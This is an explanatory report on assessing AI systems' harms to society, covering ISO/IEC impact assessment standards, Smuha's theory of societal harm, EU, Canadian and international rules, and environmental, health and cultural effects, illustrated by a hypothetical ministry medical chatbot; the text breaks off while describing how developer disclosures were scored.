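# Harms of AI Systems to Society: Environmental Damage, Public Health, and Fit with Local Culture and Values

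## What an AI impact assessment is and which harms to society it covers

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of what an AI system does, or may do, to people, groups and society. The organization that develops, supplies or uses the system carries out the study, ideally before anyone depends on it, and revises the study while the system is in use. The British trade association techUK points out in its guide *Why consider AI system impact assessments* that companies and public bodies already assess how their projects affect the environment, human rights, privacy and security. They can reuse some of that work for AI.

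A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has written two standards that deal with AI impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers how an organization manages all its AI and requires an impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, covers only the assessment. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is the British edition of the same text. The standard provides guidance, and according to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, it does not require certification. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require parts of an impact assessment.

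ISO/IEC 42001 and BSI's edition of 42005 define an AI impact assessment in almost the same way. Under the 42001 definition, an organization identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The 42005 definition requires only that impacts be "considered", which an organization could do without reducing any harm. However, 42005, the later standard, also contains a clause on measures against harms, so the difference may be only in wording.

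An impact assessment is easy to confuse with a risk assessment. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a risk assessment starts from the organization's own objectives and looks for whatever might help or hinder them, although it must also cover consequences for individuals and societies. An impact assessment starts from the people affected. techUK makes a different distinction, in which impact assessments identify foreseeable effects and risk assessments set strategies for reducing them. That distinction is hard to maintain because ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessments, includes a clause on measures. In practice, the impact assessment supplies material for the risk assessment, and an organization may do both together.

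An invented case illustrates the procedure. A health ministry offers the public a chatbot for medical advice in six languages. A local contractor builds the chatbot around a language model that the ministry rents from a company abroad. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Until now the ministry has run a telephone line on which nurses give advice in two of the six languages.

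### How an organization carries out an assessment

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 (January 2025) lists procedural matters to settle first, including who does the assessment, at what stage of the system's life, and what falls within its scope. The scope can be the whole system or one component, and it can include a description of the organization's own role. Three organizations could each assess the chatbot and arrive at different lists of harms. The model company knows how it trained the model but knows little about the ministry's patients, and the reverse is true of the ministry.

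An organization with hundreds of AI systems may not want to assess each of them in full. ISO/IEC's draft allows triage, in which a brief version of the assessment shows whether a system is "high-risk" and needs the full one. The organization must define "high-risk" in writing. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard applies an impact assessment to all of the company's AI systems. Triage takes less work, but it can miss some harms. For example, a system that does very little to any one person can pass a short screening and still use a great deal of electricity over millions of conversations.

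ISO's page on the standard (2025) recommends assessments throughout the system's life, from design to monitoring after release. Microsoft's teams complete the assessment early, typically when they define the product's vision and requirements. Reviewers approve it before development starts, and the team updates it at least once a year. Changes are easy to make at that early stage, but there is nothing yet to measure, so a first assessment consists largely of forecasts.

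An assessment begins with a description of the system. The headings in BSI's edition include the system's functions, purpose, intended and unintended uses, data, models, and place of deployment, with a separate entry for geographical area and languages. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a paper on how to communicate the results of assessments, uses a shorter form with five components: purpose, deployer, subject, capability and domain. For the chatbot, the purpose is advice on symptoms and medicines, the deployer is the ministry, the subjects are the residents who ask for advice, the capability is answering questions in ordinary language, and the domain is health. Because the description limits the assessment to one particular use, the same model would need a separate assessment if a bank used it.

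Next, the ministry lists everyone with a stake in the chatbot. The standards call them "interested parties", defined as any person or organization that can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes it is affected. BSI's edition has one heading for directly affected parties and another for other relevant parties. Patients and nurses clearly belong under the first. Residents near the data centre that runs the model may never have heard of the chatbot, and the ministry will find them only if it looks beyond its own users.

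*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several templates, describes this step in Microsoft's template. Product teams fill out a table with a row for each stakeholder and columns for the benefits and harms that stakeholder may experience. The table works well for groups the team has identified, but it has no obvious row for harm to society as a whole.

The assessment then covers the benefits and harms that could arise when the system works as its makers intended, when it fails, and when it is subject to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC's draft defines as unintended use that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. For example, a man with chest pain might consult the chatbot when he should call an ambulance. An annex to the standard contains a taxonomy to help assessors identify benefits and harms. CMS gives accountability, transparency,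 fairness, reliability, security, privacy and environmental impact as examples of its categories; BSI's product description (2025) has a similar list that includes safety but not the environment. Neither list mentions public health or culture. Both are only selections, but they suggest a taxonomy built mostly around the qualities of a well-made system, and an assessor who works from those headings alone could miss two of the harms that matter most for the ministry.

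According to CMS, the assessor estimates the magnitude and likelihood of each impact. The organization needs a scale that covers both likely but minor harms and unlikely but serious ones. A clause in the standard deals with setting such scales and thresholds for "sensitive" uses, meaning those that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. These uses may then go to a higher level for approval or further review.

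The ratings help the organization choose measures. The ministry might have the chatbot pass any mention of chest pain to a nurse, or hold back one of the six languages until doctors who speak it have tested the answers. Someone then approves the assessment, and CMS notes that the procedure should specify who signs off and when the organization needs outside validation. Organizations can adapt the example template in the last annex, which follows the same order, from system information to failure and misuse.

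The assessment continues after approval. ISO/IEC's draft lists many changes that should prompt a reassessment, including new users, new data, a change in the system's performance, new laws and new locations. The organization should reassess before it makes the change. If the ministry wanted to add a seventh language or the contractor swapped in a newer model, the old assessment would no longer be enough.

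A weakness of all these assessments is that the organization that wants to use the system also sets the scope, defines high-risk, chooses whom to consult and rates the harms. Under ISO/IEC's draft, it should make documentation of its process available to interested parties "where appropriate", but the organization decides what is appropriate. It also has little incentive to look hard for harms, since, as techUK concedes, impact assessments "are not easily tied to commercial need". An assessment is therefore best read as a record of what an organization looked for and found.

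### The areas of societal impact

Under ISO/IEC 42001 an organization must have a process for assessing the consequences of its AI systems for societies as well as for individuals and groups. Harm to a society means, roughly, a setback to an interest that its members hold in common. The standard's guidance on controls gives examples of where to look, and the consultancy AvISO reproduces the passage. It has five areas:

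- environmental sustainability, including natural resources and greenhouse gas emissions;
- the economy, including jobs, trade, taxation and whether people can get financial services;
- government, including law-making, criminal justice, national security and the spread of false information for political advantage;
- health and safety, including whether people can get healthcare, how doctors diagnose and treat them, and harm to body or mind;
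- culture and values, along with norms and traditions, where the example is misinformation that causes bias or harm.

The impacts can be good or bad in every area. The listed areas are examples, so an organization may add others. This report covers three of them: the environment, population health, and culture and values.

The examples differ a lot in how much they help the assessor. Natural resources and emissions can be measured in units, and healthcare and diagnosis at least point to events that someone could count. For culture the only example is misinformation, which is an odd choice, since an answer can be accurate and still violate its readers' norms. Thamer James' *ISO 42001 societal impacts of AI systems* (2025), another consultancy's paraphrase, leaves out misinformation and refers to the impact on "biases and norms". Elsewhere, ISO/IEC 42001 lists culture, traditions, values, norms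 and ethics among the external circumstances that an organization may need to consider, again without indicating how to identify them.

Other guides do not fill this gap. *Impact Matters!* (2026), a paper that presents an audit method for AI projects, describes ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance on which topics an assessment should cover. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) goes further by providing questions, including whether the project team has sufficiently considered the system's wider impacts on future generations and the biosphere, but a team can answer yes to that question without having measured anything.

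The hypothetical chatbot could do harm in all three areas. Generating electricity for the data centres that run it may add to greenhouse gas emissions. The chatbot may wrongly reassure people with early signs of a serious illness, so that patients across the country see a doctor later. In a community where families decide together about an elderly parent's treatment, it may present the decision as the patient's alone in every conversation, and so work against a norm the community values.

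### Four terms for counting effects

To estimate the size of a possible harm, an assessor has to make some choices that the standards largely leave open. The nine terms that ISO/IEC's draft itself defines do not include the four terms below.

The *baseline* is what would have happened without the AI system, and the system's effect is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome at the baseline. If nurses on the telephone line gave wrong advice in five calls out of a hundred and the chatbot does so in four, the chatbot has reduced wrong advice compared with the nurses, even though it still gives some. The baseline can differ from person to person. Speakers of the four languages that the telephone line never covered may have asked a relative, searched the internet or done nothing, and nobody recorded the outcomes.

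The *system boundary* sets which activities, places and years an assessor counts as part of the system's effects. A narrow boundary might include the electricity used to answer patients' questions but leave out the electricity used to train the model and manufacture the chips.

The choice of which effects to include in an assessment can affect whether AI looks good or bad. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment, and sorted them by the level at which the effects arise. The computing level covers the resources and pollution that go into hardware, training and running a model. The application level covers the immediate effects of a particular use, such as a better-managed electricity grid. The systemic level covers slower changes in behaviour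 and institutions, such as people consuming more of something when a saving makes it cheaper. Of the environmental studies, 82% presented AI's effects as mainly positive. The figure was 92% for studies of applications and 53% for studies of systemic effects, but only 11% of the environmental studies looked at the systemic level.

Luna Carmeno and colleagues suggest that the optimism may partly be explained by narrow boundaries and by the many studies that examine tools designed to benefit the environment. Their percentages are shares of papers grouped by tone, so they don't measure how large the benefits or the damage are. They do show where researchers have looked. Just 1% of the studies of human well-being dealt with the computing level, where harm to people living near mines and data centres would appear.

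*Attribution* means assigning a share of an observed harm to one cause, such as one AI system. If asthma becomes more common in a district with a data centre, a motorway and a cement works, attribution means working out how much of the increase each one caused. The answer can depend as much on convention as on fact. The ministry rents a model that already exists, so it could argue that the emissions from training would have occurred without the chatbot, which is a claim about the baseline. It could instead accept a share of those emissions in proportion to its use. Both positions are defensible, but they give very different totals.

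*External damage* is harm to people who are not party to the activity that causes it. When a power station burns more gas to supply a data centre, people downwind breathe the exhaust even though they neither own the data centre nor use the chatbot. The ministry pays the model company for each conversation, but its accounts will not show this damage unless a tax or regulation has included it in the price.

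## How harm to society differs from harm to persons and groups

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm in *Beyond the individual* as a wrongful setback to an interest, including non-physical setbacks such as the breach of a right. She sorts the harms that AI can cause by whose interest is set back. Individual harm sets back one person's interest. Collective harm sets back the similar interests of many people, and is the sum of the harms to each of them. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large, and according to Smuha it goes beyond the sum of harms to individuals.

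Smuha's main example is a biased facial recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. A man it treats unfairly suffers individual harm. All the people it treats this way suffer collective harm, even if they are strangers to one another. Everyone in the country, including people who never pass one of the cameras, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the damage to that interest is the societal harm. She gives two more examples. When a campaign uses AI to profile and manipulate voters, it damages an election that also matters to people who never saw the messages. When officials rely on a system they cannot explain to decide on welfare benefits, a claimant may lose money, and the officials can no longer answer to the public for the legality of their decisions.

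The word "wrongful" makes the definition harder to apply, because an assessor can measure a setback but has to make a moral judgement to call it wrongful. Smuha also notes that the law protects people against only some wrongful setbacks. In an impact assessment, it seems sensible to look for setbacks first and argue about wrongfulness afterwards, since otherwise an organization could leave out an effect because it considers its own conduct proper.

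### Collective harm, external damage and structural risk

A collective harm can be very large without being a societal harm. If the health ministry's chatbot told ten thousand patients to take the wrong dose, the harm would still be collective. A general loss of trust in medical advice would be a societal harm, because it would also affect people who had never used the chatbot. Definitions of systemic risk, a term also used in EU law, tend to draw the line by scale instead. Those collected in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) emphasize effects on large portions of a whole system, whether or not these amount to more than the sum of many small effects.

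Whether damage is external depends on who took part in the activity. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) begins with a factory owner who releases poison into a stream and a girl in the next village who drinks the water and dies. The damage is external because she had no part in the factory's business, but it is an individual harm because she is the only victim. Societal harm can fall on a business's own customers, for instance when a norm weakens among the people who use a chatbot.

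Structural risk is defined by its causes. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objects that analysts usually divide AI risks into misuse and accidents, and so look only at the last step before the harm. A technology can also change people's circumstances and incentives so that competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. For example, the interlocking timetables of European railways before the First World War forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians believe this helped to bring about the war, although nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if a change in one person's or organization's behaviour would not have made the harm much less likely. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off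 the slide.

A structural risk can lead to an individual harm. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Conversely, harm to society can come from plain misuse, such as the deliberate manipulation of an election. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, also points out that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague edges.

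### Smuha's argument

Smuha argues that some interests belong to society at large. Legal remedies for harm from AI, at least in the EU, mostly rely on an individual showing that her own rights were breached or that she was directly injured. These remedies will miss many harms to society, so lawmakers should add mechanisms that work without an identified victim.

One objection to the claim that interests can belong to society is that a society consists of people, so harm to it must be harm to some of them. *You Can't Get There From Here* (2025), a paper on the future of information science, takes this view in passing when it describes environmental degradation and the marginalization of groups as "ultimately felt at the individual level". Smuha's facial recognition example does not refute this view, because each citizen might personally want to live among equals. The harm to society would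 then still be the sum of harms to individuals, but it would include the whole population instead of only the people the system discriminates against.

Inequality is a better example for her side. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unfairness in a model's outputs, in the decisions people make with them, and in how resources, opportunities and risks are distributed across society. A doctor could examine every patient separately and never see that one group receives worse care, because inequality only appears when groups are compared. Still, someone who favours reduction can reply that inequality is bad only because of what it does to people.

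The objection combines a claim about value with a claim about method. The claim about value is that harm to society matters only because it matters to people. The claim about method is that an assessor can find all harm to society by examining people one at a time and adding up their injuries. We can accept the claim about value and still reject the claim about method, because the injury to each person may be too small to notice, may come decades later, or may be the loss of something that nobody can restore for herself alone. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, give the example of widespread surveillance, which may make people less willing to speak up for social change. A person who refuses to share her data still lives in a society under surveillance. Smuha calls societal harm a type of its own, which suggests that she also rejects the claim about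 value, though her legal conclusion does not require her to.

Smuha's claim about the law is generally true. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, and they can waive some of its protection by consenting. Smuha identifies three obstacles to relying on such rights. People may not know that an AI system has harmed them (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the practice because they gain from it (the egocentrism problem). She acknowledges exceptions. Some organizations can complain on behalf of people whose data rights a company has breached, though they must still show that a person's right was breached. In the Dutch *Urgenda* case of 2019, campaigners successfully used human rights law against climate change,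 a danger to society.

American securities law provides a rough test of whether harm to society also hurts the companies responsible. Listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to outsiders should appear in their filings if it regularly leads to lawsuits, fines or lost revenue. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they had filings from both before and after. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of the incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for 2% of those that damaged the information supply, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

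Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that harms of this kind fall on everyone, so no single person can hold the company to account. The figures fit that explanation but do not establish it, since companies may also leave out risks that are hard to foresee. One of their own examples fits it poorly. Changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and its parent company did not mention this type of risk in its filings, even though the outlets were identifiable and could say what they had lost. Companies may therefore leave out risks to identifiable victims if those victims have no practical way to make them pay.

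Smuha looks to EU environmental law for mechanisms that don't depend on a victim. Under that law, public authorities enforce standards, and developers of projects with significant effects must first carry out an environmental impact assessment in which the public can take part. The European Environment Agency gathers and publishes independent information. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives members of the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and challenge unlawful decisions in court, without having to prove a personal injury. Smuha proposes equivalents for AI, including mandatory impact assessments that organizations publish and open to comment. The ISO standards fall well short of this because they let the organization decide whether to publish.

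The proposals address Smuha's three obstacles fairly well. Public monitoring reduces the knowledge gap, and a right to sue without personal injury removes the need for a victim who has enough at stake and has not consented. A lawsuit on behalf of many people could also deal with small injuries, but it would help less where those people had agreed to the practice. Measurement is a bigger difficulty because, as Smuha concedes, oil spills and air pollution are easier to monitor than the decline of the rule of law. She suggests breaking such interests down into parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. Environmental law is also an imperfect model, since a UN committee found in 2017 that the EU did not fully comply with the convention's rules on access to justice.

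### Lawful systems whose effects add up

In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, the trade policy adviser Heidi Lund extends Smuha's work to AI products that comply with the law. Lund examines small influences that accumulate as millions of people use the same products for years. A million recommendations that push a population towards the same behaviour may do harm even though no single one does. Lund divides the risks into informational ones, such as the spread of misleading content; cognitive ones, such as lasting changes in how people interpret information; and behavioural ones, such as designs that encourage dependence.

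One example is "SkinnyTok", a social media trend. When a user pauses on a video about weight loss, the recommendation system treats the pause as interest and shows more extreme videos and less medical advice. Each video may be legal. European product safety law focuses on physical or psychological harm that is concrete enough to trace to a product, and the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques, but Lund finds that no authority has a clear mandate to deal with long-term effects on society. She recommends that regulators recognize these risks explicitly, apply existing laws more consistently and get better access to companies' data, but she does not propose new legislation.

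The evidence is weaker for chatbots than for social media. The National Board of Trade relies partly on large social media experiments that long predate today's chatbots, including a 2012 study of political mobilization with 61 million participants. It acknowledges that researchers still dispute the size of effects such as filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with, and that evidence of effects on trade is limited. It also assumes that language models do not adapt their answers to individual users, and therefore sees the main danger as models presenting disputed matters to everyone as settled. That assumption is out of date for assistants with memory. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how such an assistant can learn which explanations a user accepts and offer similar ones in later conversations, without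 giving any single answer that a reviewer would reject.

### Vagueness and overreach

The literature gives some support to the criticism that "harm to society" is too vague to assess. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) uses "societal harm" to cover indirect effects, worsening inequalities, and damage to social values. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) counts institutions and democratic norms themselves among the things that can be harmed. Smuha finds no definition of a "societal interest" in EU law, although she takes the values listed in the EU's founding treaty, such as equality and democracy, as clues.

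It is best to assess harm to particular interests, such as health or the environment, rather than to society in general. Li and colleagues argue that an assessment has to name an adverse outcome and then examine how AI use relates to it, because a change in users is not in itself a harm. People often ask for advice because they want to change. Researchers can't test the claim that a chatbot harms society, but they can test whether fewer people in a district see a doctor within a week of chest pain by comparing the number with a baseline. This approach works well for health and the environment but less well for culture, where people may disagree about whether an outcome is adverse.

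Another worry is that the idea of societal harm invites needless regulation. The National Board of Trade replies that medicines, food additives and financial products undergo safety checks without halting innovation. The comparison shows that such rules can coexist with innovation, though it gives little indication of how much they would burden AI. Thomas and Bartolo raise a more serious worry, that governments could use a societal harm such as disinformation as a pretext to silence opponents. They reply that without regulation the same power stays with unelected technology companies, and that the public should use the language of societal harm for its own purposes. That is a reason to act, but it does not remove the danger. The National Board of Trade describes China as the power best able to intervene against lawful but socially harmful content, and as one that does so without individual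 freedoms or due process. Smuha's procedural rights offer some protection, since they let the public challenge the state as well as alert it.

### Hard cases for the definition

Derek Parfit discussed cases in which many acts together do harm although none of them makes anyone worse off in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In his paper responding to that chapter, Kagan imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one factory. People who breathe in enough molecules become ill, but each owner can say that one molecule more or less makes no difference. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argued in 2005 that a single drive for pleasure does no climate harm and that the duty to act on climate change lies mainly with governments.

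Kagan thinks the owners are usually wrong. He gives the example of a butcher who orders 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so only one in every 25 customers triggers an order. A customer who does not know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, so the expected harm of each purchase is the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if *n* acts together cause harm *B* and one unknown act triggers it, the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*. If the acts together also produce a benefit *g* that is smaller than *B*, each act does more expected harm than good.

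A person's chance of making a difference can be much smaller than the average suggests. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post on the debate, explains, someone who knows about the reserves in a supply chain may have good reason to believe that sales are far from the point at which anything changes. There may also be cases where no single act triggers a change. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person and each raising the current by too little for the victim to feel. According to *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), another blog post, he answers that at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different, since otherwise the victim could never get from no pain to agony. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that he dismisses too quickly the possibility that pain is like a heap of sand,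 where no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap. *What Is the Point of Helping?* finds her reasons decisive against Kagan, but philosophers have not settled the question.

An impact assessment can avoid much of this dispute because it judges the ministry's decision to run the chatbot, not one patient's decision to ask a question. The ministry's decision covers every prompt, so it would have to count the electricity for all of them, even if the electricity for one made no difference to anyone. The same problem arises again when the chatbot's total emissions are a tiny part of the world's. In that case, the expected harm is a reasonable estimate unless someone has better information about thresholds.

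Kagan also rejects assigning everyone an equal share of the total. Suppose five people save 25 lives when any four of them would have been enough. Equal shares credit each person with five lives, although the other four would have saved all 25 anyway. The same problem arises if the ministry accepts a proportionate share of the emissions from training its model. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but it does not measure how much difference the ministry's decision made.

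Some deaths can be predicted only statistically. If power stations supplying data centres raise the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people, ten deaths are expected, but no doctor could say which ten. Ten people would still lose their lives, so our inability to identify them does not make the deaths a societal harm. On Smuha's definitions the deaths are best classed as a collective harm, though there may also be a societal harm to the common interest in clean air. Kagan's reasoning about expected harm supports counting the ten deaths even though the victims can't be named. An assessor should count them only once, not under both public health and harm to society.

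The hardest case is a tradition that fades while every user is content. Suppose patients like that the ministry's chatbot leaves medical decisions to them alone, and twenty years later few families still decide together, but nobody has complained. Smuha's egocentrism problem explains why the lack of complaints proves little, since each patient gained something and may not have noticed or cared what was happening to the practice. But it does not show that anyone suffered a wrongful setback, and some patients may have been glad to escape relatives who overruled them.

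Some further facts would support calling the change a harm. People who still value the custom may be unable to keep it up, because a family discussion requires a willing family. The chatbot may have partly produced the contentment. Li and colleagues point out that, in general, repeated choices can reflect what people have already seen as well as any independent preference. Later generations may regret never having had the option. If none of this is true, and users, non-users and their children all prefer the new way with a fair knowledge of the old, it is hard to see whose interests have suffered. Someone who believes that a society has interests apart from those of its members could still call the change a harm, but an assessor who reported it as one would need to explain whose interests it harmed.

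## What laws require and what developers report

The main laws and rules on AI do not require anyone to assess all three harms together. EU law covers public health best. Canada's rules cover health and ecosystems, but only for certain government decisions. Culture is covered mostly by voluntary guidance. Beyond these rules, the public depends on what developers choose to disclose, and they disclose less about environmental impact than in 2022.

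### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. It covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits, except safety systems for water, gas and electricity supplies.

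The organization describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It identifies the categories of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It also explains how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to a national supervisory authority, and public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database. In similar cases, the organization can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the system's provider.

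The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed it to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amendments also let an organization complete parts of the assessment by citing its data protection impact assessment, a separate study that EU privacy law requires. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the survival of Article 27 but warns that organizations could use this option to narrow the assessment to data protection. The wording limits that risk somewhat, because the option applies only where the data protection assessment already meets the obligation. For example, a study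 of how a ministry stores patients' messages would not meet an obligation to consider whether the advice makes them ill.

All three harms could in principle come under Article 27, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has provisions on healthcare, environmental protection and cultural diversity. But the assessment it requires has to name risks to categories of people or groups, so it is poorly suited to harms without identifiable victims. The assessment is also tied to the system's use "in the specific context", so an organization could easily overlook people living near a distant data centre.

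Even if the ministry with the medical chatbot were in an EU country, Article 27 might not apply to it. Annex III covers systems that triage emergency patients or decide who is eligible for healthcare, and a chatbot that gives general advice does neither. The chatbot might count as a medical device, which can also make a system high-risk, but Article 27 does not apply to systems that are high-risk for that reason.

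### Systemic risk in EU law

Since August 2025 the AI Act has also placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which, like the one the ministry rents, can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risk". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definition, which sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through either the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the models.

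Public health is therefore explicitly included. Damage to the environment or to a culture could count as an effect on society as a whole, but the first condition gives developers a fairly good argument for leaving both out. Electricity use is not specific to advanced capabilities, because a weaker model with as many users would also use a lot. Poor fit with local norms is not specific to them either, because a weaker model may fit worse than an advanced one.

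The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives these two harms little more prominence. It singles out four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must also look for other risks, including those to public health and society as a whole, but they have more discretion over any they find. The Code is voluntary, and the European Union's amending regulation says such codes have "limited legal effect" because following one does not create a presumption that a developer complies with the law.

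The AI Act's separate rules on energy require developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used. They provide the documentation to regulators on request, so the public may never see it. Developers who release a model openly are exempt unless it poses a systemic risk. The Commission must also ask European standards bodies for documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume. This requirement seems to have survived the 2026 amendments. Osborne Clarke was unsure whether they had deleted it, but the official text only adds a paragraph to the relevant article.

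The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms and search engines, uses the term "systemic risk" more broadly. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated as one (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that from January 2027 its developer, OpenAI, will have to assess risks to public health, mental well-being, minors, elections and media pluralism, among others. OpenAI will also have to reduce these risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

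The Digital Services Act does not limit systemic risk to the effects of advanced capabilities, so it more easily covers harm from ordinary bad health advice. How much of ChatGPT its duties cover is less clear. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Where both EU laws apply to a system, the assessment under the Digital Services Act is the starting point. That act does not list the environment among the risks, and its strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than most public services have.

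### Canada, the Council of Europe and UNESCO

Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2019. The requirement applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit, so a chatbot that only gives medical advice would probably not need one. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them.

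The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points for measures, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system falls into, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III, or "high impact". The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II.

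Questions about impact account for 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. The impact questions cover the health and well-being of individuals or communities and the "ongoing sustainability" of an ecosystem. The tool deals with the effects of automating a decision, so it would more readily register harm to fish stocks from automated decisions on fishing licences than emissions from the computers that process the applications. The government's description of the tool does not mention culture.

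Two features of the scoring could hide societal harms. A department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question, so one that has never studied a system's effect on an ecosystem may score the same as one that has studied it and found no harm. A department also needs only 62 points to qualify for the deduction, and measures for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth 67, so it could qualify without consulting anyone or doing anything about health or the environment.

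In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. Its four parts are an analysis of the system's context, consultation with affected people, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. States that join the Council's convention on AI must have some way of assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they do not have to use HUDERIA. Because HUDERIA covers democracy as well as individual rights, it can address some of the societal harms that Smuha describes. It covers environmental and cultural harms mainly where they affect somebody's rights.

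UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for governments that buy AI systems. It puts into practice UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which calls for continuous assessment of AI's human, social, cultural, economic and environmental impacts and has a chapter on health. The recommendation has the widest coverage of any of the instruments, but neither it nor the assessment is legally binding.

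| Instrument | Binding? | Environment | Health | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Yes, from December 2027 | Through rights | Through rights | Through rights |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| EU Digital Services Act, systemic risk | Yes | Not named | Yes | Media pluralism only |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Yes, for federal departments | Yes, ecosystems | Yes | Not named |
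| HUDERIA | No | Through rights | Through rights | Through rights |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the underlying recommendation |

Other laws can fill some of the gaps. For example, a data centre that runs its own gas turbines may need an air permit, and China requires AI output to conform to national values. These laws regulate a particular activity or output and do not require anyone to study an AI system's overall effects.

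### What developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models.

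For each subject, a source scored 0 if it contained nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. For environmental costs, the scorers looked at information about hardware and resource use. The scores measure disclosure, so a developer with very high emissions could still score 3 if it documented them in enough detail.

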